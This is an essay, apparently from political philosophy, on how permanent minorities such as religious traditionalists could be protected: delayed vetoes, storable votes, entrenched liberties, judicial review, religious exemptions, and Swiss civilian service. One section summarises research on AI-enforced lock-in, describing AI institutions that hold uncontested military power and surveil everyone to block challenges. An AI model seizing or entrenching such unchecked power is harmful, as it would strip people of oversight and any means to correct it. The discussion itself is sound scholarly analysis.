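A veto that only delays a decision limits what a community can demand for its consent. If the majority loses 1 for each year it waits and the veto lasts ten years, the tenth community can demand at most 10 instead of 82. In a long reflection, the majority might lose almost nothing by waiting ten years, and the veto would then give a holdout little power and a community little protection.

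Courts can check whether a verdict harms a community and whether an exemption would be enough, though in Bosnia families waited months for such a ruling. Courts would have an easier job if communities could vote against a proposal without vetoing it. Strict unanimity doesn't allow this, because a single "no" blocks the proposal. In *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016) compared unanimity with majority rule plus a separate veto, and found that the latter combined voters' information better. A community with doubts could record them with a "no" vote and save the veto, with published reasons, for verdicts it could not accept.

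Another remedy is to let the majority override a refusal if it pays compensation. In 1972 the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished three ways for the law to protect an entitlement. Under a property rule, such as a veto, others can take the entitlement only at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, such as compulsory purchase of land, others can take it if they pay damages that a court or another public body sets. If the entitlement is inalienable, even the holder can't sell it. In the example with ten communities, a court could order the majority to pay each of them 2. The verdict would go ahead, nobody would end up worse off, and no community would gain by holding out.

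This works only if the court knows that the loss is 2. The communities would exaggerate their loss, and judges drawn from the majority might underestimate it. A court would also underpay poor communities if it measured their loss by what they could afford, as in the Kaldor-Hicks example. Parents who refuse any sum for a child's unaltered mind are in effect claiming that it is inalienable. A liability rule suits disputes about galaxies and taxes much better than disputes about children.

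Even for land, the power to force a sale did not improve results in Winn and McCarter's laboratory experiment. People lost 19.4% of the possible gains when buyers had that power, slightly more than when they did not. A gentler approach is to make refusing more expensive. DeSantis, McCarter and Winn tested a rule under which an owner who rejects an offer has the property reassessed for tax at no less than the amount offered, and they report that it led to more successful purchases. But the tax is the same whether an owner loves his childhood home or is bluffing. Applied to the traditionalists, it would tax them for refusing on grounds of conscience.

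Rationing vetoes avoids the need to judge anyone's motives. If a community has only three vetoes a century, using one over a tax dispute leaves two for matters of faith. Storable votes apply a similar idea to ordinary voting. Everyone gets one vote per decision but can save votes to cast together later. Suppose 60 people disagree with 40 on three decisions, and each of the 60 casts one vote every time. The 40 can save their votes from the first two decisions and win the third by 120 to 60.

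In 2008 the economists Alessandra Casella, Thomas Palfrey and Raymond Riezman studied how storable votes would work for permanent minorities. The majority can save votes too, and it has more of them, so in their model the minority wins only when it cares a great deal about a decision and the majority cares little. Total welfare therefore falls only slightly, and sometimes rises. In their experiments, minorities won about as often as the theory predicted. Storable votes deal with much of the intensity problem, and nobody can use them to hold out, because no single person's consent is necessary.

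Saving votes would do less for very small groups. If everyone in the 83% majority cast one vote for enhancement, the traditionalists would each need their votes from 42 decisions to outvote them without allies, and the forty monks would each need votes from more than 200 million decisions. The majority also cares strongly about enhancement and would probably save its own votes for the same decision.

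## Liberties placed beyond the vote

Entrenchment places a rule beyond ordinary majority change, so a majority can't simply vote to stop forty monks from praying. The monks could never save up enough votes to protect their monastery. Entrenchment also gives them less power than a veto, which would let them stop everyone else from reaching the stars. Constitutions commonly entrench freedom of conscience, worship and association, and many also protect the right to raise a family. People have these liberties whether or not they belong to a registered community. Since the liberties give nobody control over how others live, a holdout also has little to bargain with.

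### Basic liberties and unamendable clauses

Rawls gave the best-known philosophical argument for treating some liberties as special. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing who they would be in it or what religion they would hold. He thought nobody who took moral or religious duties seriously would risk belonging to a faith that the majority was free to suppress. The people choosing would therefore secure certain basic liberties for everyone, including liberty of conscience, and give them priority over other goals. A government could limit a basic liberty only for the sake of other basic liberties, not to make society richer.

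Rawls gives basic liberties priority over wealth, which rules out weighing the dissenters' losses against everyone else's gains, as the calculation of the best voting threshold did. The majority could not justify taking the monastery's chapel for a spaceport by the wealth it would create. The enhancement example is harder. The majority can argue that an enhanced mind gives a child more freedom to think and choose, while the traditionalists can argue that redesigning the child violates the parents' freedom of conscience. Rawls allows basic liberties to limit one another, so their priority over wealth doesn't settle which claim should give way.

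Most constitutions entrench liberties by making them harder to change than ordinary laws. Germany's Basic Law, for example, requires two thirds of both chambers of parliament for an amendment. Like any supermajority rule, this doesn't protect a minority from a large enough majority, such as a bloc of 83%. The amendment procedure also needs protection, because if a simple majority can change it, 51% can abolish the two-thirds requirement in one vote and the liberty in the next.

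Article 79(3) of the Basic Law goes further and forbids some amendments. Even a unanimous parliament may not remove the protection of human dignity or basic principles such as democracy and the federal system. But freedom of religion and the rights of parents are in other articles, which parliament can amend as long as it respects human dignity. The traditionalists would need a ruling that redesigning a newborn's mind violates human dignity, and the 83% might argue that dignity requires the redesign.

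### Whether judges should have the last word

In many countries a court would make that ruling. Waldron (2006), in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, objects to letting judges overrule an elected legislature on such questions. He sees no general reason to think that courts protect rights better. He argues that judges get caught up in precedent and the wording of texts, and notes that the fifty-page opinion in *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 American abortion case, has only a few paragraphs on the moral issues. British members of parliament, by contrast, debated abortion, homosexuality and the death penalty seriously in the 1960s and reached liberal results. Waldron also thinks judicial review is undemocratic, because judges settle their disagreements by majority vote too, but are few and unelected.

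Defenders of courts often say that a majority should not judge its own case. Waldron replies that whoever has the last word, voters or judges, will be judging their own case. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued more subtly that majority decisions have no authority over people whose rights the majority doesn't respect, so a court that correctly enforces those rights makes a society more democratic. Waldron answers that no society has entirely correct views about rights, and that people can reasonably ask only that their fellow citizens take rights seriously and try in good faith to work out what they are.

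The 83% would easily pass that test because they would have spent centuries on the question. Waldron's view might apply best to a society that had completed a long reflection, which would make judges a poor source of help for dissenters there.

Fallon (2008), in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, grants for the sake of argument that courts are no better than legislatures at identifying rights. He asks which mistakes are worse. American federal courts require criminal juries to be unanimous because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one, even though a majority vote on the balance of the evidence would produce more accurate verdicts. If violating a right is likewise worse than protecting it too much, there is a case for giving both the legislature and the courts a veto.

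Suppose 100 proposed laws would violate rights and another 100 would not, and the legislature misjudges a fifth of each group. It passes 20 laws that violate rights and rejects 20 harmless ones. If a court that makes mistakes just as often, but independently of the legislature, must also approve each law, only 4 laws that violate rights pass, while 36 harmless ones fail. The total number of mistakes is still 40, but far fewer of them are violations.

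Fallon's argument helps the traditionalists less than it seems to. Judges drawn from the 83% would probably share the legislature's mistakes. Fallon also assumes that legislatures are more likely to violate rights by acting than by failing to act, which the majority would deny in this case. He would give courts a smaller role when two fundamental rights conflict, because overprotecting one means underprotecting the other. The majority sees a dispute between a parent's conscience and a child's claim to enhancement as such a conflict.

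The legal scholar Allan Hutchinson (2009) thinks Waldron and Fallon both assume too readily that there are reliable grounds for deciding disputes about rights correctly. Without such grounds, he argues, claims about which institution gets better results depend on claims about which procedure is fair. Many supporters of a long reflection are betting that people could eventually find such grounds, but they may be wrong.

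One compromise is weak review, in which a court can declare that a law threatens rights but the legislature has the final say. Rosalind Dixon, replying to Waldron, defends weak review in general but allows that stronger powers for courts may suit democracies that work badly. Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms comes close to weak review because legislatures can override some of its rights for renewable five-year periods. Quebec used this power in 2019 to stop many public employees, including teachers, from wearing religious symbols at work. An override makes a majority admit what it is doing, but a majority that is sure it is right may not mind.

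Waldron's argument assumes that democratic institutions work reasonably well and that most people care about one another's rights. Where these assumptions fail, he thinks courts may have a role in protecting "discrete and insular minorities", a phrase from a 1938 United States Supreme Court opinion. He takes "insular" to mean that a group shares too few interests with outsiders to build coalitions. But a group doesn't qualify just because it keeps losing, and he gives the example of Bolsheviks in the United States. He also warns against treating firm religious or ethical convictions as prejudice.

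The traditionalists partly fit this exception. They can't find enough allies on enhancement, and the people who outvote them don't have their own consciences at stake. But they might have plenty of allies on other subjects, and the majority may sincerely disagree with them without despising them. Their claim would be stronger if people came out of the reflection with contempt for anyone who remained unpersuaded.

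Even then, courts would help only if judges had more sympathy for the traditionalists than voters did. Waldron notes that judicial review can do nothing for a minority whose rights have no support in society. He adds that the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against school segregation was not enough, and that Congress eventually had to pass strong civil rights laws.

### How well written rights work

A government that controls the police and the army can ignore its courts and its constitution. Madison called written rights "parchment barriers" for this reason. Chilton and Versteeg (2016), in *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?*, tested the effects of six political rights. They expected that rights exercised through organisations, such as the right to form political parties, would work better than rights exercised alone, because the organisations would have the motive and the means to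 defend them.

In *Freedom of Religion*, a chapter of their later book, they report a global statistical analysis in which countries whose constitutions protect religious freedom tend to respect it more in practice. They also found better outcomes where constitutions protect trade unions and political parties, but not where they protect free speech or freedom of movement, or prohibit torture.

Chilton and Versteeg, in *Our Theory on How Rights Matter in a Nutshell*, explain the difference by what citizens must do to punish a government. They first have to agree that it has violated a right, and people with different ideas about free speech may not. They then have to act together, even though each of them would be safer staying home while others protest. A church can persuade its members that the government has broken the constitution and assure them that others will protest too. This can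 work even in a country without independent courts, if its rulers want to appear to follow the rules.

These associations between laws and behaviour don't prove that the written right made the difference. Countries that already respect religion may be more likely to protect it in their constitutions. The averages are also a poor guide to how a government will act when it is determined to break its word. Chilton and Versteeg compare constitutional rights to speed bumps because the rights slow a government down but can't always stop it.

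The finding is nevertheless encouraging for dissenting communities. The traditionalists have elders, schools and 200 million members, and could cause serious trouble for a majority that broke its promise to them. Forty monks could not do much alone, but other religious groups might defend them because they rely on the same right. A small community therefore has reason to prefer a general right to religious freedom over a special privilege for its own monastery. The general right would not help much if the other groups thought refusing enhancement had nothing to do with religion. An isolated parent who objected on private moral grounds would be in the weakest position.

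National constitutions since 1789 have also typically lasted less than twenty years, according to *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton. If half of all constitutions failed every twenty years, only about 3% would survive for a century, and practically none for a thousand years. The actual failure rate is not constant, as the age of the United States Constitution suggests, and a liberty can outlive a constitution if the next one includes it. But a reflection of ten thousand years would need promises to last many times longer than any written constitution has.

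### Settling a question too early

A guarantee that did last would create a different problem. A permanent right to refuse enhancement for one's children would settle a moral question that the reflection was meant to examine, before it began. If people later discovered that unenhanced children suffered a terrible wrong, they could not act on it. Founders have entrenched wrongs before. The United States Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves.

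A defender of permanent guarantees can reply that the guarantees leave the moral argument open. The majority gives up only the use of force, and may still conclude that the traditionalists are wrong, say so and try to persuade them. But whether force is justified is also a moral question, and one of the most important a reflection could consider. The reply works better for liberties that people need to find the reflection's mistakes. People can't test a conclusion if they are afraid to doubt it, publish their doubts or meet others who share them. That supports permanent protection for conscience, speech and association, but it doesn't obviously support a permanent power over a child's mind.

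Review dates would let people correct a mistaken guarantee. Suppose the right to refuse enhancement came up for review every fifty years. The traditionalists could plan a generation ahead, and the majority could compare enhanced and unenhanced children before each vote. The default would matter a great deal. If the guarantee lapsed unless a majority renewed it, and had a 90% chance of renewal each time, its chance of surviving ten reviews would be about 35%. If it continued unless 90% voted to end it, the 83% could not end it alone. A repeal could also take effect thirty years after the vote, so that parents with young children at the time would not lose the right while raising them.

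A purely procedural guarantee could give everyone the right to speak, vote, hear the majority's reasons and appeal against unfair treatment, without protecting any particular way of life. This prejudges the reflection least, and it suits a minority that expects to win people over. It offers the traditionalists much less, because the 83% could give them a fair hearing and then enhance their children anyway. It is also not entirely neutral, since a system built around open debate favours people who are willing to revise their beliefs.

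These kinds of guarantee can be combined. It would make sense to protect conscience, speech and association permanently, set review dates for contested claims such as the right to refuse enhancement, and rely on fair procedure for deciding how to spend common resources. The traditionalists might rightly object that this gives the weakest permanent protection to what they care about most, but a permanent mistake would also be worst for the children.

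### Promises that AI could enforce

Advanced AI might make a promise last much longer than a constitution does. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to build institutions that faithfully pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

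The argument starts with storing the values. A written promise leaves gaps, and nobody can ask the Bible's writers what they would have thought of a new technology. But an AI system could learn what the parties to a promise meant by it across thousands of hypothetical cases, and people could consult the system when a new case came up. Keeping the stored information intact would be fairly easy. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of corruption each year, independently of the others, and the system repairs any copy that disagrees with the majority. With three copies, the majority would be wrong about once in 3,400 years, and with five, about once in 100,000.

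Stopping the AI systems from changing their values as they learned would be harder. The institution could start fresh copies of the original system to judge difficult cases, or take a majority vote among systems with different experiences. As a last resort, it could forbid any reasoning that might change its values, but this would halt the philosophical progress that a long reflection is meant to allow. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure of this part of the argument. It also depends on solving the alignment problem, which means making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their designers intend.

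The institution would also need to defend itself. If it had uncontested military and economic power, they argue, it could watch everyone else closely enough to prevent a serious challenge. Groups that distrusted one another could enforce a compromise this way, by designing AI systems that represented all their interests and giving those systems the military power to hold everyone to it.

This would protect the traditionalists if the majority later changed its mind about its promise. They would not need votes, sympathetic judges or protesters on their side. But a badly designed promise would last as long as a good one, and their descendants might want something different from what the founders asked for. The traditionalists would also be living under a power that nobody could resist if it misunderstood its instructions.

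Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution might be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. This would avoid settling moral questions too early, but voting and reflection produced the verdict against the traditionalists. Stability could also increase gradually over hundreds of years, with no clear moment at which values became fixed. A minority that waited for such a moment before objecting might object too late.

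Goldstein and Salib doubt that an institution with uncontested power would emerge in a liberal society. No institution in history has had such power, and elections, separate branches of government and individual rights exist partly to prevent it. They see no reason why many different groups would agree to give up these safeguards. Groups that want to bind themselves already have contracts, legislation and elections, which vary in strength and duration, and it isn't clear that they would prefer a deal that lasted practically for ever. Goldstein and Salib don't oppose entrenchment itself, and they expect that societies with AI voters would need constitutional rules to stop someone from manufacturing a majority.

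This criticism concerns how likely lock-in is, whereas *AGI and Lock-in* mostly argues that it is possible. The paper also suggests that values might stabilise without much deliberate effort if people stopped ageing, technology stopped changing, and AI systems served any goal equally well. Dividing power would not necessarily prevent this, because if 83% of humanity held the same view, a hundred independent governments could all enforce the same verdict.

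If Goldstein and Salib are right, a minority can't count on anyone to keep a promise permanently, and has to make sure that people still have reasons to keep it. They describe one way to do this, from a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. A rich elite that fears a revolution can promise to share its wealth, but the poor know it may stop sharing once the danger has passed. Extending the vote to the poor makes the promise credible, because they then help set taxes. This works because the poor are numerous. The traditionalists already have the vote, but with 2% of the electorate they would still depend on others to keep the promise.

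## Exemptions and conscientious refusal

People are more likely to keep a promise when keeping it is easy, and an exemption is often the easiest promise for a majority to keep. It excuses some people from a rule that still binds everyone else. In the enhancement example, the traditionalists could refuse enhancement for their own children without needing a veto over everyone else's. Deciding who qualifies is hard, because people who merely find a rule inconvenient would also like to be exempt.

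### The legal test

American courts have developed a four-step test for religious exemptions. The objector must first show a sincere belief, which need not be true. In *United States v. Ballard* (1944), a fraud case against leaders of a faith-healing movement, the Supreme Court ruled that a jury could consider whether the defendants believed their claims, but not whether the claims were true. This rule would help dissenters after a long reflection, since the majority's certainty that they were mistaken would not count against them at this stage.

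The objector must then show that the rule places a substantial burden on their religious practice. Adell Sherbert, a Seventh-day Adventist in South Carolina, lost her job at a textile mill because she wouldn't work on Saturdays. The state refused her unemployment benefits because she had turned down other jobs for the same reason. In *Sherbert v. Verner* (1963), the Supreme Court held that making her choose between her faith and her benefits was like fining her for Saturday worship.

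The government can still win if it proves that the rule serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive means would achieve it. South Carolina argued that people might fake religious objections to Saturday work. The Court replied that the state had no evidence of this and that, even with evidence, it would have to show that it couldn't prevent fraud in some other way.

*Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) shows why the last two steps matter. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16, and fined Amish parents who took theirs out after eighth grade. The Court agreed that states have a strong interest in education, but asked what another year or two of school would add for children who were already learning to farm in an Amish community. The state had to justify applying the rule to these families, which is much harder than justifying the rule in general. Justice William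 Douglas dissented in part because the Court had considered the parents' wishes without finding out what most of the children wanted, which would be impossible to ask if the children were newborns.

The Court largely abandoned the test in *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990). Oregon had denied unemployment benefits to two drug counsellors who lost their jobs for taking peyote, an illegal hallucinogen, at a Native American Church ceremony, and the Court ruled against them. Under *Smith*, as NACo's *St. Mary's Catholic Parish v. Roy* explains, a neutral law that applies to everyone needs only a rational basis, even if it incidentally burdens religion. Justice Antonin Scalia admitted that leaving exemptions to legislatures would put less common religious practices at a disadvantage, but considered this an "unavoidable consequence of democratic government". That offers little reassurance to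 a permanent minority. The enhancement verdict covers every newborn and doesn't mention religion, so under *Smith* the traditionalists would probably lose.

Congress restored the old test almost unanimously in the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993, though the Court later ruled that the Act could not bind the states. Small religious groups benefited from this law because larger ones wanted the same protection.

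The Supreme Court has also narrowed *Smith*. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), parents in Maryland objected to storybooks about sexuality and gender that their county had introduced in elementary schools. The county had at first let parents withdraw their children from these lessons, but stopped, saying that the growing number of requests was disrupting classes. The Court ordered the county, by six votes to three, to let the children out while the case continued. The majority held that even a neutral policy must pass the strict test if it threatens a child's religious upbringing in the way Wisconsin's law did. The county failed that test partly because it still allowed children to miss other lessons. Goos (2026) argues in *The New Frontier of Free Exercise* that the Court should have upheld the policy under *Smith*.

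If a storybook can burden a religious upbringing, redesigning a child's mind surely can. The traditionalists would therefore have a good case on sincerity and burden. The dispute would then be about the majority's interest in enhancement, which judges who accepted the verdict would probably find compelling. The traditionalists' best hope would be the requirement to use the least restrictive means. If people could choose an equally good treatment at eighteen, the majority would have no need to impose one at birth. But if enhancement worked only on newborns, the judges would have to decide how much the children would lose without it, a question the majority would already have answered during the reflection.

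### Barry's dilemma

The political theorist Brian Barry thought most exemptions made little sense. In *Culture and Equality* (2001), he argued that if the reasons for a law are good enough, it should apply to everyone, and if the reasons for an exemption are good enough, there should probably be no law. Suppose a state requires motorcyclists to wear helmets but exempts Sikhs, whose turbans don't fit under them. If helmets save enough lives to justify requiring them, they would save Sikh lives too, and if the state can safely let Sikhs decide for themselves, it could let everyone decide. Zala notes that Barry accepted exemptions as acts of generosity or social prudence, but not as requirements of justice.

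One weakness of Barry's dilemma is that many rules work well as long as most people follow them. An army that needs 90,000 of 100,000 eligible men can excuse 2,000 pacifists, but it can't excuse everybody. In the enhancement example, whether exemptions are workable depends on the purpose of the verdict. If humanity needs enhanced people to run a civilisation among the stars, enhancing 98% of newborns should be enough. If the purpose is to help each child, every exemption leaves a child without that help, and the dilemma applies in full.

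A rule can also burden some people far more than others. Suppose a rule benefits everyone by 10 units and burdens most people by 1, but burdens a small group by 50 because it violates their religious duties. Most people end up 9 units better off and the small group 40 worse off, so there is a good reason for the rule and a good reason to exempt the group. Philosophers have defended such exemptions in several ways. Zala mentions Will Kymlicka's appeal to fair terms of integration, Jonathan Quong's to fair equality of opportunity, and Paul Bou-Habib's to equal opportunity for well-being.

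Barry replied that the Sikh has the same opportunity as everyone else to wear a helmet and ride. He thought people should accept the disadvantages that follow from their beliefs because, unlike a physical disability, a belief can be reconsidered. *Multiculturalism and Equal Treatment* argues that even if religious practices result from choices, an exemption is sometimes the only way to respect citizens as ethical subjects. After a long reflection, it also seems odd to tell people they can reconsider their beliefs if they have just spent centuries doing so and still hold them.

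Barry's approach could help dissenters by pressing lawmakers to consider objections before they make a rule. They might find that they could offer enhancement to every family without requiring it. But if a majority is determined to have its rule, removing the option of an exemption leaves the minority with nothing. The 83% majority would not give up enhancing 98% of newborns just to treat everyone alike.

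### Whether religion is special

The American cases protect religion, but a traditionalist might object to enhancement for entirely secular reasons. In *Why Tolerate Religion?*, the legal philosopher Brian Leiter (2012) argues that religious duties shouldn't earn exemptions when equally serious secular obligations of conscience don't. He thinks religion differs from other commitments because it combines absolute demands with beliefs that are insulated from ordinary reasons and evidence. The demands may deserve respect, but secular people feel them too, and insulation from evidence is no reason for special treatment.

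Boucher and Laborde (2014), in *Why Tolerate Conscience?*, object that Leiter uses "insulated" in two ways. Sometimes he means that believers ignore evidence against their beliefs, which is also true of fanatics about politics or physics. At other times he means that no evidence could count for or against the beliefs, which seems equally true of some secular moral convictions. Neither meaning sets religion apart. They add that he doesn't explain why secular conscience deserves respect if it is insulated from evidence too.

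If exemptions were only for people whose convictions respond to evidence, a majority that regarded all remaining dissenters as unreasonable could refuse them all. Dissenters would be safer if exemptions depended on what a conviction means to the person who holds it. In *Liberalism's Religion* (2017), the political theorist Cécile Laborde defends exemptions for commitments that people can't give up without remorse, shame or guilt. This standard would cover both the monk and the secular parent who thinks redesigning a child is a betrayal.

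Some important commitments don't fit even this definition. During the Gulf War, Israel gave its citizens gas masks. Masks that fitted over a beard cost more than twice as much as ordinary ones, and the state gave them free to ultra-Orthodox men. Akiva Nof asked for one too. He claimed no religious or moral duty to keep his beard, but the Israeli Supreme Court ruled in his favour, and one judge said that a beard can be part of a person's identity. Few people would begrudge Nof his mask, but if anything that matters to someone's identity can earn an exemption, courts have to compare how much different things matter to different people, and anyone can exaggerate.

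Leiter sees this danger. He accepts that religious and secular conscience should in principle have equal claims, but he opposes a general system of exemptions for either and thinks the state should refuse any exemption that shifts burdens onto other people.

### Who pays for an exemption

Exempting one person often means someone else has to do more. Connecticut once gave every employee an absolute right not to work on their Sabbath. If a shop needed five of its ten employees on Sundays and four refused for religious reasons, five of the other six would have to work every Sunday. In *Estate of Thornton v. Caldor* (1985), the Supreme Court struck down the law because it took no account of the burden on employers and other employees.

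Exemptions can also burden people who have little connection with the objector's religious life. The Christian family that owned Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft stores, believed that four kinds of contraceptive could cause abortions. Federal rules required the company's health insurance to cover them. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the Court exempted the company by five votes to four under the Religious Freedom Restoration Act. The majority thought women could still get the contraceptives free, because insurers already paid for them under an arrangement for religious non-profits. But in 2020 the Court allowed a much broader exemption that did not require employers to use this arrangement. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, cited the government's own estimate that between 70,500 and 126,400 women would lose free contraception.

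The law professors Douglas NeJaime and Reva Siegel argued in *Conscience Wars* (2015) that claims like Hobby Lobby's differ from those of Sherbert or the Amish because Hobby Lobby's owners objected to being complicit in what other people did, and other people bore the consequences of their refusal. NeJaime and Siegel also worried that a large movement that has lost a political fight might use such claims to continue it. If one doctor refuses to treat patients for reasons of conscience, they may only have to make a short journey to another, but if most doctors in a region refuse, patients there can't in practice exercise their legal right to treatment.

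Numbers were also central when the Supreme Court heard *St. Mary Catholic Parish v. Roy* in November 2026. Colorado pays for every four-year-old to attend preschool, but participating preschools may not turn families away because of sexual orientation or gender identity. The Archdiocese of Denver wants its preschools to receive the money while admitting only families who support Catholic teaching. According to CBS News' *Supreme Court seems likely to side with Catholic preschools*, the archdiocese oversees 34 of the more than 2,000 preschools in the programme. Justice Brett Kavanaugh suggested that families with same-sex parents could easily go elsewhere. Walsh (2026), in *Can This Religious Preschool Exclude LGBTQ Families and Still Get State Funding?*, quotes Justice Samuel Alito as saying there was little evidence that any such family had failed to find a place.

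Most justices seemed to favour the Catholic preschools, though their remarks at argument do not always predict their votes. Justice Elena Kagan asked whether the next case would involve parents who wanted their children kept apart from the children of same-sex couples in public schools. An average of 2% also does not help a family whose only nearby preschool is Catholic. Colorado's lawyer could reasonably say that the archdiocese was asking for public money, unlike parents who want the government to leave their children alone.

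The traditionalists' exemption would place little burden on other adults if traditionalists only left their own newborns unenhanced. The burden would be greater if traditionalist midwives refused to assist at the births of enhanced children. It would be reasonable to allow such refusals only where the families could easily find another midwife.

### Refusing to serve

A long reflection might require people to take part in a common project, much as states require young men to serve in the army. Conscientious objectors have long sought exemptions from that duty. American law once limited these exemptions to people whose objection came from religious belief, which it defined as belief in a Supreme Being. Daniel Seeger left open whether God existed but sincerely opposed all war. In *United States v. Seeger* (1965), the Supreme Court ruled that he qualified because his belief filled the same place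 in his life as belief in God fills in a religious person's. Six years later, the Court denied exemptions to men who objected only to the Vietnam War. By that reasoning, someone who rejected a single verdict of the reflection might have a weaker claim to exemption than someone who refused to help carry out any verdict.

European human rights law reached a similar position much later. Vahan Bayatyan, a Jehovah's Witness in Armenia, offered to do civilian work instead of military service, but Armenia had no such scheme and sent him to prison. In *Bayatyan v. Armenia* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this violated his freedom of conscience. It noted that nearly all European countries with conscription had already introduced alternatives.

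Alternative service reduces the burden on everyone else because the objector still does useful work. If it is longer or harder than military service, it can also reveal who is sincere, because a committed pacifist still has a reason to choose it and someone who only wants an easier life does not.

Until April 2009, Swiss men who wanted to do civilian service had to convince a panel that they had a genuine conflict of conscience, and they had to serve 50% longer than soldiers. The government then abolished the panel and kept the longer service as proof of sincerity. Admissions quadrupled within a year.

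| Year | Men admitted to civilian service | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1,632 | Panel still examined applicants |
| 2009 | 6,720 | Panel abolished in April |
| 2010 | 6,826 | First full year without the panel |
| 2011 | 4,670 | Application rules tightened in February |
| 2013 | 5,423 | No further change shown |
| 2025 | 7,211 | A record |

The figures up to 2013 come from ZIVI (2014), the Swiss civilian service office, and the last from Keystone-SDA's *According to exit polls, the public has approved the Civil Service Act* (2026). The panel had turned down very few people; only 3.6% of applicants were unsuccessful in the first half of 2008, according to Swissinfo's *Civilian service boosts numbers*. So the panel must have kept numbers low mainly by discouraging men from applying. Some of these men may have had no real objection to the army. Others may have been sincere but unable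 to face explaining themselves to strangers. The figures can't show how many were in each group.

The extra length alone evidently did not deter many people, probably in part because the two kinds of service differ in other ways. If a man finds a day in a care home half as unpleasant as a day in barracks, a day and a half of civilian service is only three quarters as unpleasant as a day in the army. Even modest obstacles, however, seem to have had some effect. After the surge, Swissinfo's *Access to civilian service to be complicated* reported that the government planned hurdles such as a conversation in which officials would try to interest applicants in the army. Admissions fell by almost a third in 2011.

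The Swiss Times' *Almost a third of applicants for civilian service do RS first* (2024) reports that 2,199 of the men who switched to civilian service in 2023 did so after finishing their initial military training. Some had probably changed their minds about war, but others may have noticed that they had few days left to serve. A man with 20 days of army service remaining owed only 30 days of civilian service.

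In June 2026, Swiss voters approved new restrictions on civilian service by 52.5% to 47.5%, according to Le News' *Swiss vote to restrict civilian-service alternative for young men* (2026). A man with 20 days of military service left will now owe at least 150 days of civilian service if he switches. The reform is supposed to cut admissions to about 4,000 a year, out of a pool of 30,000 to 35,000 fit young men, according to SwissCommunity's *Tightening access to civilian service*. But it will be just as hard on someone who sincerely becomes a pacifist during training as on someone who switches for convenience. It also moves civilian service away from its original purpose, since a system designed to reach a target number is no longer just a test of sincerity.

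European human rights law limits how unpleasant a state may make the alternative to military service. After Bayatyan's arrest, Armenia introduced civilian labour service that lasted 42 months, compared with 24 in the army, and gave the military a role in supervising it. Four Jehovah's Witnesses refused to do it. In *Adyan v. Armenia* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in their favour because the service was not genuinely civilian and its length was punitive.

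### Refusing to pay

Most people contribute to a common project with money, and courts have been much less sympathetic to those who refuse to pay. Edwin Lee, an Amish farmer and carpenter, didn't pay social security taxes for his Amish employees because his faith taught that the community should care for its own members. In *United States v. Lee* (1982), the Supreme Court accepted that he was sincere and that the tax burdened his religion, but ruled against him unanimously. It reasoned that the tax system could not work if people could withhold payment whenever government spending violated their beliefs.

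Congress had nevertheless exempted self-employed Amish people from this tax, and after the decision it extended the exemption to Amish employees of Amish employers. People who take the exemption also give up the benefits, so they have less reason to fake a conversion just for a bigger income. The law also requires their religious group to have existed since 1950 and to support its dependent members. The 1950 cutoff prevents people from founding a church to avoid the tax, but it also excludes any sincere community that formed later, as the traditionalists might.

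Pacifists can't give up the benefits of an army in the same way, because it defends them whether or not they want it to. Some have asked instead for a peace-tax fund, which would let them pay their full taxes on condition that none of the money went to the military. Supporters have introduced bills for one in Congress since 1972, but none has passed. Priscilla Adams, a Quaker, asked the courts for similar relief under the Religious Freedom Restoration Act and lost in 1999.

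A peace-tax fund would have little effect unless it changed how much the government spent on the army. Suppose the government collects 1,000 in taxes, including 20 from pacifists, and spends 200 on the army. If it puts all of the pacifists' money into hospitals, it can move 20 of other people's money from hospitals to the army and still spend 200 there. The pacifists might reasonably feel less complicit because their own money did not pay for weapons, even though the fund did not reduce military spending.

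### Paying for what many people value

The case for making everyone pay could be much stronger in a distant future. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor, defines moral public goods as things that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for them. Examples today include an end to poverty and the protection of nature. The essay offers a simple model of how a society could fail to provide such goods.

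A million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can use it for a private project, such as running simulations of themselves, or to create something everyone values, perhaps civilisations of happy people. Everyone values a galaxy's worth of their own private project a thousand times as much as a galaxy's worth of the shared good, and cares nothing for other people's private projects. Let a private project be worth 1 to its owner. If *n* people contribute, their payoffs are

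contributor: *n*/1,000

non-contributor: 1 + *n*/1,000.

If all million people contribute to the shared good, each gets 1,000. But anyone who drops out keeps a private project worth 1 and loses only 0.001 from the shared good, so each person would rather leave contributing to the others, and if everyone does that, each ends up with 1.

Governments solve the free-rider problem by taxing people, including those who don't value what the money buys. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor would prefer a way for any group to pay for what it values without forcing others to contribute. They hoped very capable AI would make voluntary contracts good enough for this, but found that free-riding would be surprisingly hard to prevent.

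The obvious contract takes effect only if enough people sign. If everyone must sign, one stubborn or confused person can block it. If 90% is enough, each person hopes to be among the other 10%. Suppose 1,000 people can each pay $1 for a shared good, and each values a dollar spent on it at one cent. If 900 sign, each signatory gets $9 of value for $1. But when people decide separately whether to sign, the contract has only about a 33% chance of success in the model. With 100 million people who each value a dollar of the shared good at a thousandth of a cent, each signatory would get $900 of value for $1, but the chance of success is only 0.001%. It hardly helps to offer signatories a small payment if the contract fails, because people still free-ride in the hope that it will succeed.

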